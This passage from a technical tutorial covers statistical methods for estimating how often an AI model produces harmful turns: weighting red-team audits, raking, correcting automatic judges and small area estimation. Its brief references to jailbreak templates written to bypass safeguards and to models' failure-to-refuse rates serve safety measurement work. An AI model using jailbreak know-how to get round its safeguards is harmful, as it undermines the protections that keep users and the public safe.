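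The usual remedy is to merge cells, which is safe when the merged cells have similar failure rates or when the red team sampled them at similar rates. Merging ordinary tasks with health and emotional advice meets neither condition. The merged cell has 7 failures in 500 audits, or 1.4%. The overall estimate doubles to 1.49% because most of the merged cell's audits come from advice turns, which make up only an eleventh of its traffic and fail four times as often as ordinary tasks. The standard error also rises, from 0.45 to 0.52 percentage points.

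Another remedy is trimming, which caps the largest weights to make the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Suppose the evaluator caps the weights in the example at 3 and divides by the new total. Ordinary tasks then count for 86% of traffic instead of 90%, and the estimate rises to 0.83%. The standard error falls only from 0.45 to 0.44 percentage points. Trimming works better when a few audits in small cells have extreme weights. Here the large weight belongs to the cell that holds 90% of the traffic, and capping it discards a traffic share that the evaluator knows for certain.

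Junker suggests using fewer variables or, as a second choice, building weights for each variable separately and multiplying them. Multiplying assumes that the variables are unrelated. In his student survey, the multiplied weights produce a sample that is 47% male, although the university is 50% male, a mismatch that calibration removes.

### Calibration weighting when only the totals are known

Post-stratification needs the population count of every cell. An evaluator may know instead that 1% of turns concern security and chemistry and that 30% are in languages other than English, with no figure for security turns in other languages. In their 1990 report *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, the statisticians Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set out a general method for using such totals. Each sampled unit $i$ starts with a weight $d_i$ and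 has a list of recorded characteristics $x_i$. The new weights $w_i$ should stay as close as possible to the old ones while reproducing the known totals:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i\in s} G(w_i,d_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in s} w_i x_i=\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i ,$$

where $s$ is the sample and $G$ measures the distance between a new weight and an old one.

Different distances lead to different weights. With $G=(w-d)^2/2d$, the solution is $w_i=d_i(1+\lambda^{\top}x_i)$, where the numbers in $\lambda$ take whatever values make the totals match. With $G=w\log(w/d)-w+d$, setting the derivative $\log(w_i/d_i)$ equal to $\lambda^{\top}x_i$ gives

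$$w_i=d_i\,e^{\lambda^{\top}x_i}.$$

This second version is raking. When the known totals are the row and column totals of a table, the exponential is the product of a row factor and a column factor. The evaluator can find these factors by scaling the rows to their known totals, then the columns to theirs, and repeating until both match.

Post-stratification is the case in which $x_i$ records only which cell a unit belongs to. Units in the same cell with the same starting weight get the same new weight, which is determined by the cell's known count, so all distances give the same weights. Zhang, in *Post-stratification and calibration*, therefore calls post-stratification the finest form of calibration.

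The minimisation does not use the audit results. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) treats this as the distinguishing feature of design-based calibration weights. An evaluator can therefore compute one set of weights and use it for every kind of harm. Nobody can tune the weights towards a convenient harm rate, provided the evaluator chooses the totals before looking at the results.

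### A table raked by hand

Suppose the month's log contains 700,000 turns in English and 300,000 in other languages. The totals for the three kinds of turn are also known, but not how many turns of each kind were in each language. Each of the red team's 1,000 audits initially represents 1,000 turns. Scaling each kind of turn to its known total gives the third column below, in which English has 744,000 turns, 44,000 too many. Multiplying the English cells by 700/744 and the others by 300/256 corrects the language totals but moves the totals for the three kinds slightly off. Repeating the two adjustments a few more times makes the weights match both sets of totals.

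| Cell | Audits | Turns after matching kinds | Turns after matching languages | Turns after convergence | Turns per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | 150 | 675,000 | 635,081 | 635,800 | 4,239 |
| Ordinary, other | 50 | 225,000 | 263,672 | 264,200 | 5,284 |
| Advice, English | 200 | 60,000 | 56,452 | 55,400 | 277 |
| Advice, other | 100 | 30,000 | 35,156 | 34,600 | 346 |
| Security, English | 450 | 9,000 | 8,468 | 8,800 | 20 |
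| Security, other | 50 | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,200 | 24 |

Suppose that, in both groups of languages, advice turns fail 2% of the time and security turns fail 10% of the time. Together they still contribute 2,800 harmful turns. The rest of the estimate depends on the language of the one failure among ordinary turns. The overall rate is 0.70% if that failure was in English and 0.81% if it was in another language.

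Raking fills in the missing cross-tabulation from the sample. In the audited sample, the ratio of English to other languages is three times as high for security turns as for ordinary ones, and raking preserves that threefold difference. The difference would be evidence about the population if the sample were random, but in a red-team sample it may only reflect which languages the testers speak. Deville and Särndal show that errors in the filled-in cells have little effect on the estimate when the row and column variables contribute additively. The errors matter when a combination has an additional effect of its own, for instance if a model's safeguards against security misuse are weak in one language.

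The choice of distance can also matter. With the squared distance and the same equal starting weights, each English security audit in this table would stand for minus 9.5 turns. Every total would match, but 450 audits would have negative weights. Raking keeps weights positive but can make some extremely large. Deville and Särndal therefore also offer distances that keep $w_i/d_i$ between two chosen limits, but there may be no weights within those limits that match every total.

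They prove that all these estimators have the same variance in large samples, so one can choose between them for convenience. That result applies to probability samples, in which $d_i$ is the inverse of a known chance of selection. For a red-team sample, equal starting weights are only a convention. When one failure supplies more than half of the estimate, the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to that single audit.

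Raking can also produce unstable weights or fail to converge. *Bayes-raking* (2019) lists inconsistent totals, strongly related variables, sparse tables and measurement bias among the causes. Inconsistent totals are likely when topic shares come from one usage study and language shares come from another that covers different months or products.

### Where population shares come from

A provider's own logs are the best source for cell shares, because the provider can count the turns in any cell, including combinations. The counts still depend on a classifier that assigns turns to cells, and its mistakes distort the shares of rare cells most. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the ordinary turns in the example as security and chemistry, it adds 9,000 turns to a cell that should have 10,000 and almost doubles its share. The evaluator should run the same classifier on the audits, so that cells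 are defined the same way in the sample and the population.

Outsiders can take usage shares from published studies. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated pipeline designed to protect privacy. The study covers the consumer product up to July 2025. In that time the gap between male and female users narrowed dramatically and use grew faster in lower-income countries, so shares from one year are a poor guide to the next. Evaluators are also limited to the categories in the published table. If it reports only "science", they can't work out the share of turns about chemistry.

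Anyone can download and classify the conversations in public chat collections, so these collections allow any choice of cells. WildChat holds about a million interactions between users and chatbots, and LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) take an estimate from WildChat that well-known jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safeguards, appear in about 1% of interactions. They caution that the people in such a collection are not a representative sample of users. The collection's agreement with private logs has to be checked separately.

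Shares estimated from a sample are themselves uncertain. If an evaluator classifies 1,000 random chats and finds ten about security and chemistry, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Deville and Särndal treat totals from a large survey as exact, and their example is a French employment survey of about 130,000 people. They trust its totals for age groups and education levels but not its counts for combinations of the two, which is another reason to rake.

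### Prompts with no counterpart in real use

Weights can only adjust the mix of what the red team tested. Suppose 150 of the 500 security audits used an elaborate jailbreak template that appears nowhere in the month's log, and those audits produced 40 of the 50 failures. The template forms a cell with a population share of zero, so its audits get no weight. The other 350 audits have a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 10% for all 500. The overall estimate falls only from 0.73% to 0.66%, but the estimate for security and chemistry drops by more than two-thirds. The 40 failures are still useful evidence of what an attacker could do, but not of how often it happened that month.

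The opposite gap, where users do something that no tester tried, is more dangerous because there are no audits to weight up. Kaur (2026) formalises this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts and $P$ the distribution of real ones. A run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate under $Q$. It puts no bound on the rate under $P$ without an assumption linking the two distributions, because the failures may come from prompts that are very rare in the tests but that users send constantly.

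Kaur also measured how far red-team prompts can be from real use, comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 to 0.19, while benchmark prompts and real queries had an average similarity of about 0.06. Some of that gap is expected, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects that most resemble few others. On a different measure, which compares whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so neither would be a good substitute for the other or for ordinary use.

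But LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly represents ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' prompts, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic that could test this, and argues that building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks. Until one exists, outsiders have no sound estimates of the population share of each kind of attack.

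### Choosing the target population

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates two sets of weights that evaluators often confuse. The target weights define the quantity to be estimated, and the sampling weights determine where the evaluator collects data. If the target weights are wrong, reweighting gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and more data cannot correct it.

The choice of target population can matter a lot when weighting a sample. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants about which one they mainly rely on. Survey firms routinely weight online samples to match all adults, but adoption of AI rises with education and falls with age. Weighting this sample to match all adults would shift its makeup towards that of people who don't use AI.

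No census of AI users exists, so Zou had to construct the target. Census data give the number of adults $N(a,e)$ in each age group $a$ and education level $e$. Pew Research Center polls give adoption rates by age and by education, but not by both together. Zou raked these into a full table of rates $r(a,e)$ consistent with both sets of figures, and estimated the number of AI users in each cell as $N(a,e)\,r(a,e)$.

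| Weighting | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 |
| To AI users, by age and education | 58.2% | 25.4% | about 1,800 |
| To all adults | 52.0% | 30.5% | about 620 |

Across four survey results, estimates weighted to all adults differed from those weighted to AI users by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while unweighted estimates differed by only 0.6. Weighting to the wrong population was therefore worse than not weighting at all, and it also reduced the effective sample size by about two-thirds. Zou has no outside measurement of the true market shares, so the argument for weighting to AI users depends on the definition of the population, which is sound enough here.

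Zou's target is based on counts of people, but estimating the rate of harmful turns requires each cell's share of turns. A user who sends 200 messages a month contributes 100 times as many turns as one who sends two, so each cell's count of users would have to be multiplied by its average number of turns per user.

Reweighting benchmark results to match real use can change how risks compare, even when every test result stays the same. Yu and colleagues multiplied the rates at which models failed to refuse harmful requests in AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, by the share of WildChat queries in each category. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed to refuse 19% of requests for sexual content and 15% of those about violence and extremism. Sexual requests made up 5.9% of WildChat queries, while those about violence and extremism made up 0.8%. The reweighted rates were therefore 1.15%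 and 0.12% of all queries, a roughly tenfold difference. The calculation treats the benchmark's requests as typical of what users ask in each category, and Yu and colleagues offer the results as an illustration, not as precise estimates.

They add that reweighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not necessarily for the total. In their figures, Claude 3 Opus fails to refuse 14.9% of requests on a plain average of the four categories, compared with 17.1% for Meta's smaller Llama 3 8B. When the category rates are weighted by how often each category occurs in WildChat and added up, the totals are 2.0% of queries for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. The order reverses because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which dominate the traffic.

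Hait found no such reversal on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects. Hait scored 15 models under three targets: equal weight for each subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top model scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, and the ranking of all 15 models stayed the same. Hait notes that the three targets were deliberately similar. The top model also beat the runner-up in every subject, so no set of weights could have reversed their order.

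Which of two models looks safer can depend on how the audits are weighted. Suppose a second model in the running example fails on 0.3% of ordinary turns, 2% of advice turns and 20% of security turns. On the red team's mix of audits, its failure rate is 10.7%, against 5.7% for the first model. On the month's traffic, its rate is slightly lower than the first model's, at 0.65% against 0.73%. A developer worried about everyday harm could reasonably prefer the second model, and one worried about attackers could reasonably prefer the first.

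Writing style can be part of the target too. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the voices of 1,200 invented people, then discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Because hard questions may be more likely to fail this check, the remaining questions could be easier on average than the originals. The researchers therefore sorted the original questions into ten cells by difficulty, measured by how well ten models had answered them, and weighted each cell by its share of the original benchmark. Difficulty is a better basis for cells than topic for estimating a success rate, because it predicts the outcome directly.

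Average scores for the best- and worst-served groups of personas differed by 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, probably because Truong and colleagues had chosen models of very different ability. They then simulated the public leaderboard of a coding benchmark, where scores are closer together. A model could fall 19 places or climb 14 depending on the mix of writing styles, if its competitors' scores stayed the same.

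## Combining a few human audits with automatic grades

Random sampling and reweighting both leave almost every turn ungraded. An automatic judge could grade all one million turns in the running example, and an evaluator could then use a small set of human audits to correct the judge's mistakes. How much the judge helps depends on the correction formula, and some standard formulas give a worse estimate than the audits alone.

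### Small judge errors at low rates

Two numbers describe a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity $r$ is the share of harmful turns that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless turns that it flags. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In the invented month, it flags 6,570 of the 7,300 harmful turns and 9,927 of the 992,700 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1.65% of turns when the true harm rate is 0.73%, and three in five of its flags are wrong. If 30% of turns were harmful, the same judge would flag 27.7%, which is close enough for many purposes.

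Improving the judge's sensitivity doesn't help here, because a judge that caught every harmful turn would report 1.72%, slightly further from the true rate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge's prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a floor. They publish the judge's raw figure until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and then they correct the figure. In the example the false-positive rate is six-tenths of the measured rate, so they would correct it.

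A raw rate can also be nearly right when many individual grades are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. The judge made 24 errors, but 8 were false positives and 16 were misses, so its overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

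Solving the equation above for $\theta$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for language-model judges. It subtracts the judge's false positive rate from the share of cases the judge flags, then divides the result by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example, this is (1.65% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives an estimated rate of about 0.73%.

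The correction works only if the evaluator knows the false-positive rate very accurately. Assuming a rate of 1.5% instead of 1% gives an estimated harm rate of 0.17%, while assuming 0.5% gives 1.28%. Any value above 1.65% makes the estimate negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 0.82%.

The evaluator has to estimate both of the judge's error rates from human audits. Among 1,000 randomly drawn turns, about 993 are harmless and the judge flags about ten of those, so the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The corrected harm rate then has a standard error of 0.36 points. Counting the harmful turns among the same 1,000 audits gives a standard error of 0.27 points, so the corrected estimate is less precise even though it also uses automatic grades for a million turns.

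Published applications run into the same difficulty. In the catalogue study, the labelled sample from MovieLens, a film dataset, contained only three titles that were not in the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make a similar point. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a hand-labelled set, so any raw rate below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the study replaces with zero. To avoid intervals that are too narrow, the study recalculates the result 10,000 times, resampling the papers and redrawing both error rates from their plausible range each time.

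When the judge flags nothing, $p=0$ and the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this case in a deployed system of AI agents that handle transactions.

The audits used to measure the judge's errors must also come from the population whose rate is being estimated. A judge may make more mistakes on high-risk material, so error rates measured on a convenient set of test cases can be wrong for ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates on a random subsample of the items used for their main estimate.

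### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can correct the judge's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. Let $\hat y_i$ be the judge's grade for turn $i$, which may be a yes or no or a probability, and let $\bar{\hat y}_U$ be its average grade over the whole population. The difference estimator is

$$\hat\theta_{D} = \bar{\hat y}_U + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{S_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)}{\pi_i}.$$

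The second term is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from earlier, applied to the judge's errors instead of to harm. Its expected value is the judge's true average error, so the sum is unbiased however bad the judge is. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues. The guarantee of unbiasedness requires known chances of selection, so it does not extend to audits that a red team picks by hand.

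Suppose auditors check 1,000 random turns and find 7 harmful ones. The judge flagged 20 of the same 1,000 turns, of which 6 were harmful and 14 were harmless, so its rate in the sample is too high by 2.0% − 0.7% = 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate for the whole month gives an estimated harmful rate of 1.65% − 1.3% = 0.35%.

Machine-learning researchers know the same formula as prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that prediction-powered inference and the difference estimator are identical for a population mean. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the newer name, states that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator, and extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) brings the method back to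 surveys, with a version that weights the correction by each respondent's survey weight.

Evaluators have to finalise the judge before the audits used to correct its grades. If they rewrite the judge's prompt until it agrees with those audits, the judge's errors will look smaller on the audited cases than they are elsewhere. For predictors trained on the labelled data, Mozer describes splitting the sample and correcting each part with a predictor trained on the rest.

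### Tuning how much the judge counts

In the sample above, the judge flagged 2.0% of the audited turns but only 1.65% of the month's. The sample therefore probably contains too many harmful turns, and the evaluator should lower its 0.7% failure rate somewhat. The generalized regression estimator makes the size of that adjustment explicit:

$$\hat\theta_{b} = \bar y_s + b\,\left(\bar{\hat y}_U-\bar{\hat y}_s\right),$$

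where $\bar y_s$ is the failure rate among the audits and $\bar{\hat y}_s$ is the judge's average grade for them. This version assumes simple random sampling. Setting $b=0$ ignores the judge, and $b=1$ gives the difference estimator. The slope that minimises the variance is

$$b^{*}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

Mozer shows that PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, has this form too.

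For a yes-or-no judge, the best slope equals the failure rate among flagged turns minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. In the sample, those rates are 6 in 20 and 1 in 980, so the fitted slope is 0.30. The Rogan–Gladen correction is also a special case of the formula when we estimate its error rates from the same audits. Its slope is $1/(r-f)$, which is at least 1 for any judge that does better than chance.

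| Method | Slope in this sample | Estimate from this sample | Standard error with 1,000 random audits (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0 | 0.70% | 0.27 |
| Generalized regression | 0.30 | 0.60% | 0.22 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.35% | 0.33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.19 | 0.28% | 0.36 |

Only the tuned version improves on the audits alone. Its standard error is what about 1,500 audits would give without the judge.

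The tuned estimator is also a form of calibration weighting, which adjusts the weights of the audited turns to match known totals. Here the totals are the number of turns in the month and the number that the judge flagged. Each audited turn starts with a weight of 1,000 turns. Matching the totals changes this to about 825 for each of the 20 flagged audits and about 1,004 for each of the 980 unflagged ones. The six flagged failures and one unflagged failure then represent 6 × 825 + 1,004 = 5,954 turns, or 0.60%, the same estimate as before. With a yes-or-no judge, this method is post-stratification by the judge's verdict. If the judge gives a score instead, calibration with the squared distance reproduces the regression estimator.

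### When a judge makes the estimate worse

With simple random sampling and a judge that has graded the whole population, the variance of the difference estimator is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat y)/n$. The variance from the audits alone is $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$. The untuned estimator is therefore worse than ignoring the judge whenever

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) > 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y),$$

or equivalently whenever the best slope is below one half. When harm is rare and the judge answers yes or no, this happens when fewer than about half of its flags are correct. The judge in the example is right in 40% of its flags. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.66% before the untuned estimator broke even.

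*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of precision using language models that predicted people's answers to three survey questions, one each on diet, economics and politics. It tested four models and four ways of generating the answers, and combined the predictions with answers from 100 real respondents for each estimate. Averaged over the three questions, the untuned correction lowered the effective sample size by 32% to 43%, depending on how the answers were generated. At worst, the estimate was only as precise as one from about 57 human answers alone. Tuning the slope turned the loss into a gain of 1% to 7%, which is small given the work of running a language model on every respondent.

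A judge's usefulness depends on the squared correlation between its grades and the audits, because that is the share of the variance that the best slope removes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) draws on simulations to recommend a squared correlation of at least 0.4, and treats a judge below 0.2 as too poor to use. The judge in the example catches 90% of harmful turns and clears 99% of harmless ones, but its squared correlation is 0.35. Arawjo also warns against using a judge's high agreement with people to justify testing for differences on its raw scores. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

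A fitted slope is uncertain. In the sample above, it depends mostly on how many of the 20 flagged audits were harmful, which could by chance have been four or eight instead of six. PPI++ can therefore become unstable with few human labels, so Arawjo's software pulls the fitted slope towards a steadier value. It also does not produce statistics from fewer than 15 labels.

### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

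An evaluator can use a judge's grades before the audits, to decide which turns to sample, or after them, to correct the estimate. Both uses draw on the same information. If the evaluator splits the month's turns into flagged and unflagged strata and samples each in proportion to its size, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, the same as with the tuned correction. Adding that correction within each stratum changes nothing, because the judge gave every turn in a stratum the same verdict.

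Liu and colleagues, whose tests of score-based allocation were described earlier, measured this overlap. They used the 19 question-answering systems and three datasets in which people had compared pairs of model responses, with two language models as judges. They hid the human labels, revealed a quarter of them according to each sampling design, and compared the resulting estimates with the result from the full set of labels.

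Without score strata, three published calibration methods lowered the estimate's mean squared error for every combination of preference target and judge, by between 3.5% and 38%. With ten score strata in each group of items, the same methods had effects ranging from a 0.8% reduction in error to a 3.3% increase. Fitting a separate slope in every stratum raised the error by 2.7% to 8.6%, because each slope relied on so few labels. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible slopes from the complete human labels, which no evaluator would have. Across all the datasets, even those slopes lowered the error by only 1.0% to 5.3% when the sample was stratified.

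How well more elaborate methods performed also depended on the baseline. RobustASI, which uses the judge's uncertainty to choose which items to label, beat a version of itself with uniform sampling on 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat plain proportional sampling within score strata on only four. So when a developer reports large labelling savings from a corrected judge, stratification alone might have produced them.

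Allocating audits unequally can improve precision in ways that correction can't. In the example, Neyman allocation would assign 232 audits to flagged turns and 768 to unflagged ones, lowering the standard error from 0.22 to 0.11 percentage points. But it requires a good guess at the failure rate in each stratum, and the 768 audits of unflagged turns would more often than not include none of the harmful turns that the judge missed.

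### One calibration for many groups

Audits become expensive when an evaluator wants separate estimates for many products, user groups or versions of a model. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe how Pinterest avoids labelling content for each of its experiments. A cheap classifier scores every item, and the system sorts the scores into buckets, ten in the simplest version. A language model labels one daily sample from the whole platform, which gives the share $\hat P_b$ of views in bucket $b$ that went to a given kind of content. For an experiment group $g$ in which bucket $b$ accounts for a share $c_b(g)$ of views, the estimate is

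$$\hat P(g)=\sum_b c_b(g)\,\hat P_b .$$

This method is a form of post-stratification that takes the cell shares from the group being measured and the rate within each cell from all groups combined. It assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to belong to the category in every group.

The system covers about 100 experiments and 250 groups a day. In about 300 checks against direct labelling by the language model, its 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time. Some shortfall from 95% is expected, because the direct estimates have sampling error too. These checks treat the language model's labels as the truth, so they can't reveal mistakes that the labels and the calibration share.

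The method was less accurate in an experiment that filtered out high-scoring content. The filters reduced two categories of content by 19% and 24% according to direct labelling, but by 27% and 36% according to the calibrated scores. In one of the four groups measured, the score-based estimate fell outside the interval from direct labelling, although the paper reports that all four fell inside. Filtering by score may change how scores relate to labels in the content that remains, which would explain why the method overstated both effects.

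Xu and colleagues also use the system to detect changes too small for one round of direct labelling. In one experiment, direct labelling found no significant difference between two groups ($p \approx 0.31$). The calibrated scores showed a reduction of about 4% that recurred day after day, and a test on the direction of the daily differences gave $p<0.001$. But they used the same calibration every day. If the true rate among items with the same score differed between the groups, the same error would recur each day, and the test would wrongly treat the days as independent evidence. An experiment that changed only a menu icon produced no false alarm, but it doesn't test this case.

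They acknowledge that the assumption fails for some divisions of the data. For example, an item in the art category may be more or less likely to be AI-generated than one in home decor with the same classifier score. They suggest smoothing across domains by pulling each group's rates towards the global ones.

### Calibrating on one model and grading another

Developers would like to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new model. Suppose the second model from the earlier comparison, with a true harm rate of 0.65%, writes in a style that raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The judge then flags 2.08% of the model's turns. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the first model gives 1.21%, so the second model appears much more dangerous than the first, at 0.73%, when it is actually slightly safer.

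Mozer shows that, in general, a correction shared by two groups cancels from the difference between their estimates, because it adds the same amount to both. The result is the same difference that the judge's uncorrected grades would give. If the judge's average errors in the groups are $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, the estimated difference has a bias of $\delta_0-\delta_1$, which more audits do not reduce.

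*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates when using Rogan–Gladen can be worse than not correcting at all. It tests this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The table shows results for two models' answers to the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. A perfect judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate would be 1. For Mistral Large, the difference was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

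| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Dividing by a number near zero magnified the mismatch between the models. Only the last method put the right model ahead, and even its interval excludes the true lead. On the mathematics questions, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead, even though the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the models.

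Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose running a small audit on each new model before reusing an existing calibration for it. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and generated responses with five model configurations. GPT-5 supplied the reference grades. A calibration fitted on the base configuration passed the check for a near-copy, a stronger model and a configuration with a different prompt. The check correctly rejected it for the fifth configuration, which was told to be unhelpful and whose responses the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on average, though a shift that large is easy to detect.

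When harm is rare, the shifts to detect are much smaller. In the running example, 1,000 random audits of a new model would measure the judge's average error with a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points. A shift in that error would have to reach about 0.65 points, nearly the whole harm rate, to be clearly detectable. Those audits would already be enough to compute a fresh estimate for the new model, so the check saves no audits unless the evaluator can accept a coarse one.

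Checks that take less work have not been good at predicting when a judge's calibration will fail on a new task. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) recalibrated 13 judges, which rate the probability that an answer is correct, on one kind of task and applied them to another, 1,176 times. They tested whether the difference in answer accuracy between the two tasks predicted failure. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 for answers from a second model. Recalibrating with 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for importing a calibration. Most of the judges were small open models, so the rates may differ for stronger ones, but the result favours labelling examples from the new task over trying to predict whether old labels will do.

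### Repeated judgments that share an error

Running a judge several times on each turn and taking a majority vote can remove its mistakes only if they vary from run to run. If the judge in the example had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn on each run, a vote over ten runs would remove virtually all of its 9,927 false positives, but it would remove none if the judge wrongly flagged the same 9,927 turns every time.

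Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found behaviour much closer to the second case. Seven open models judged whether 250 responses agreed with a reference answer, under three prompts and ten times each, for 52,500 judgments. If two judgments of the same item have correlation $\rho$, then $K$ judgments carry as much information as

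$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. However large $K$ becomes, the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is at most 2 here.

Shared errors are most harmful when evaluators don't use human labels. Latent class models estimate a judge's error rates from how often its repeated judgments agree, assuming that its mistakes are independent, so a judge that repeats the same mistake looks accurate. The standard version of this method underestimated the judge's total error in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. None of its 42 nominal 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value calculated from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between mistakes raised coverage to 90% on the balanced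 part of the benchmark.

The difference estimator works even when the judge's errors aren't independent, because the audits measure those errors directly, but it needs auditors who don't repeat the judge's mistakes. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards it. If auditors in the running example accepted half of the judge's false flags as harmful, the corrected estimate would settle at 1.23% instead of 0.73%, however many turns they graded. Auditors should therefore grade each turn before they see the judge's verdict.

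## Estimating many categories at once from few audits each

After estimating the overall harm rate, an evaluator usually wants to know which products, languages or kinds of behaviour are worst. A budget large enough to estimate the overall rate leaves only a few audits for each category. Suppose the model in the running example serves 40 products of equal size, and the evaluator audits 1,000 random turns, 25 from each product. The sample will contain about seven failures, so at least 33 products will show a failure rate of 0%. A product with a single failure will show 4%, more than five times the overall rate of 0.73%, so a ranking based on these figures would mostly reflect luck.

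Survey statisticians call such a subgroup a domain or a small area, even when it isn't geographic. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) explains that the problem arises because agencies design a survey to be accurate for a large unit, such as a state, and then need figures for its counties from the same data. In the early 1990s, the US Congress required poverty estimates at least every two years for areas as small as school districts.

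A direct estimator uses only the outcomes from the domain itself. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) cites a Statistics Canada guideline under which an estimate is too unreliable to publish if its standard error is more than a third of its value. For rare failures in a random sample, meeting that standard requires about nine failures per domain. At a failure rate of 0.73%, that is about 1,220 audits per product, or nearly 49,000 for all 40. Small area estimation aims to reduce the number of audits needed by combining each direct estimate with a prediction based on the other domains.

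### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Robert Fay and Roger Herriot on estimating incomes in small places. Let $\theta_i$ be the true rate in domain $i$, $z_i$ the direct estimate and $d_i$ its sampling variance. The model has two lines:

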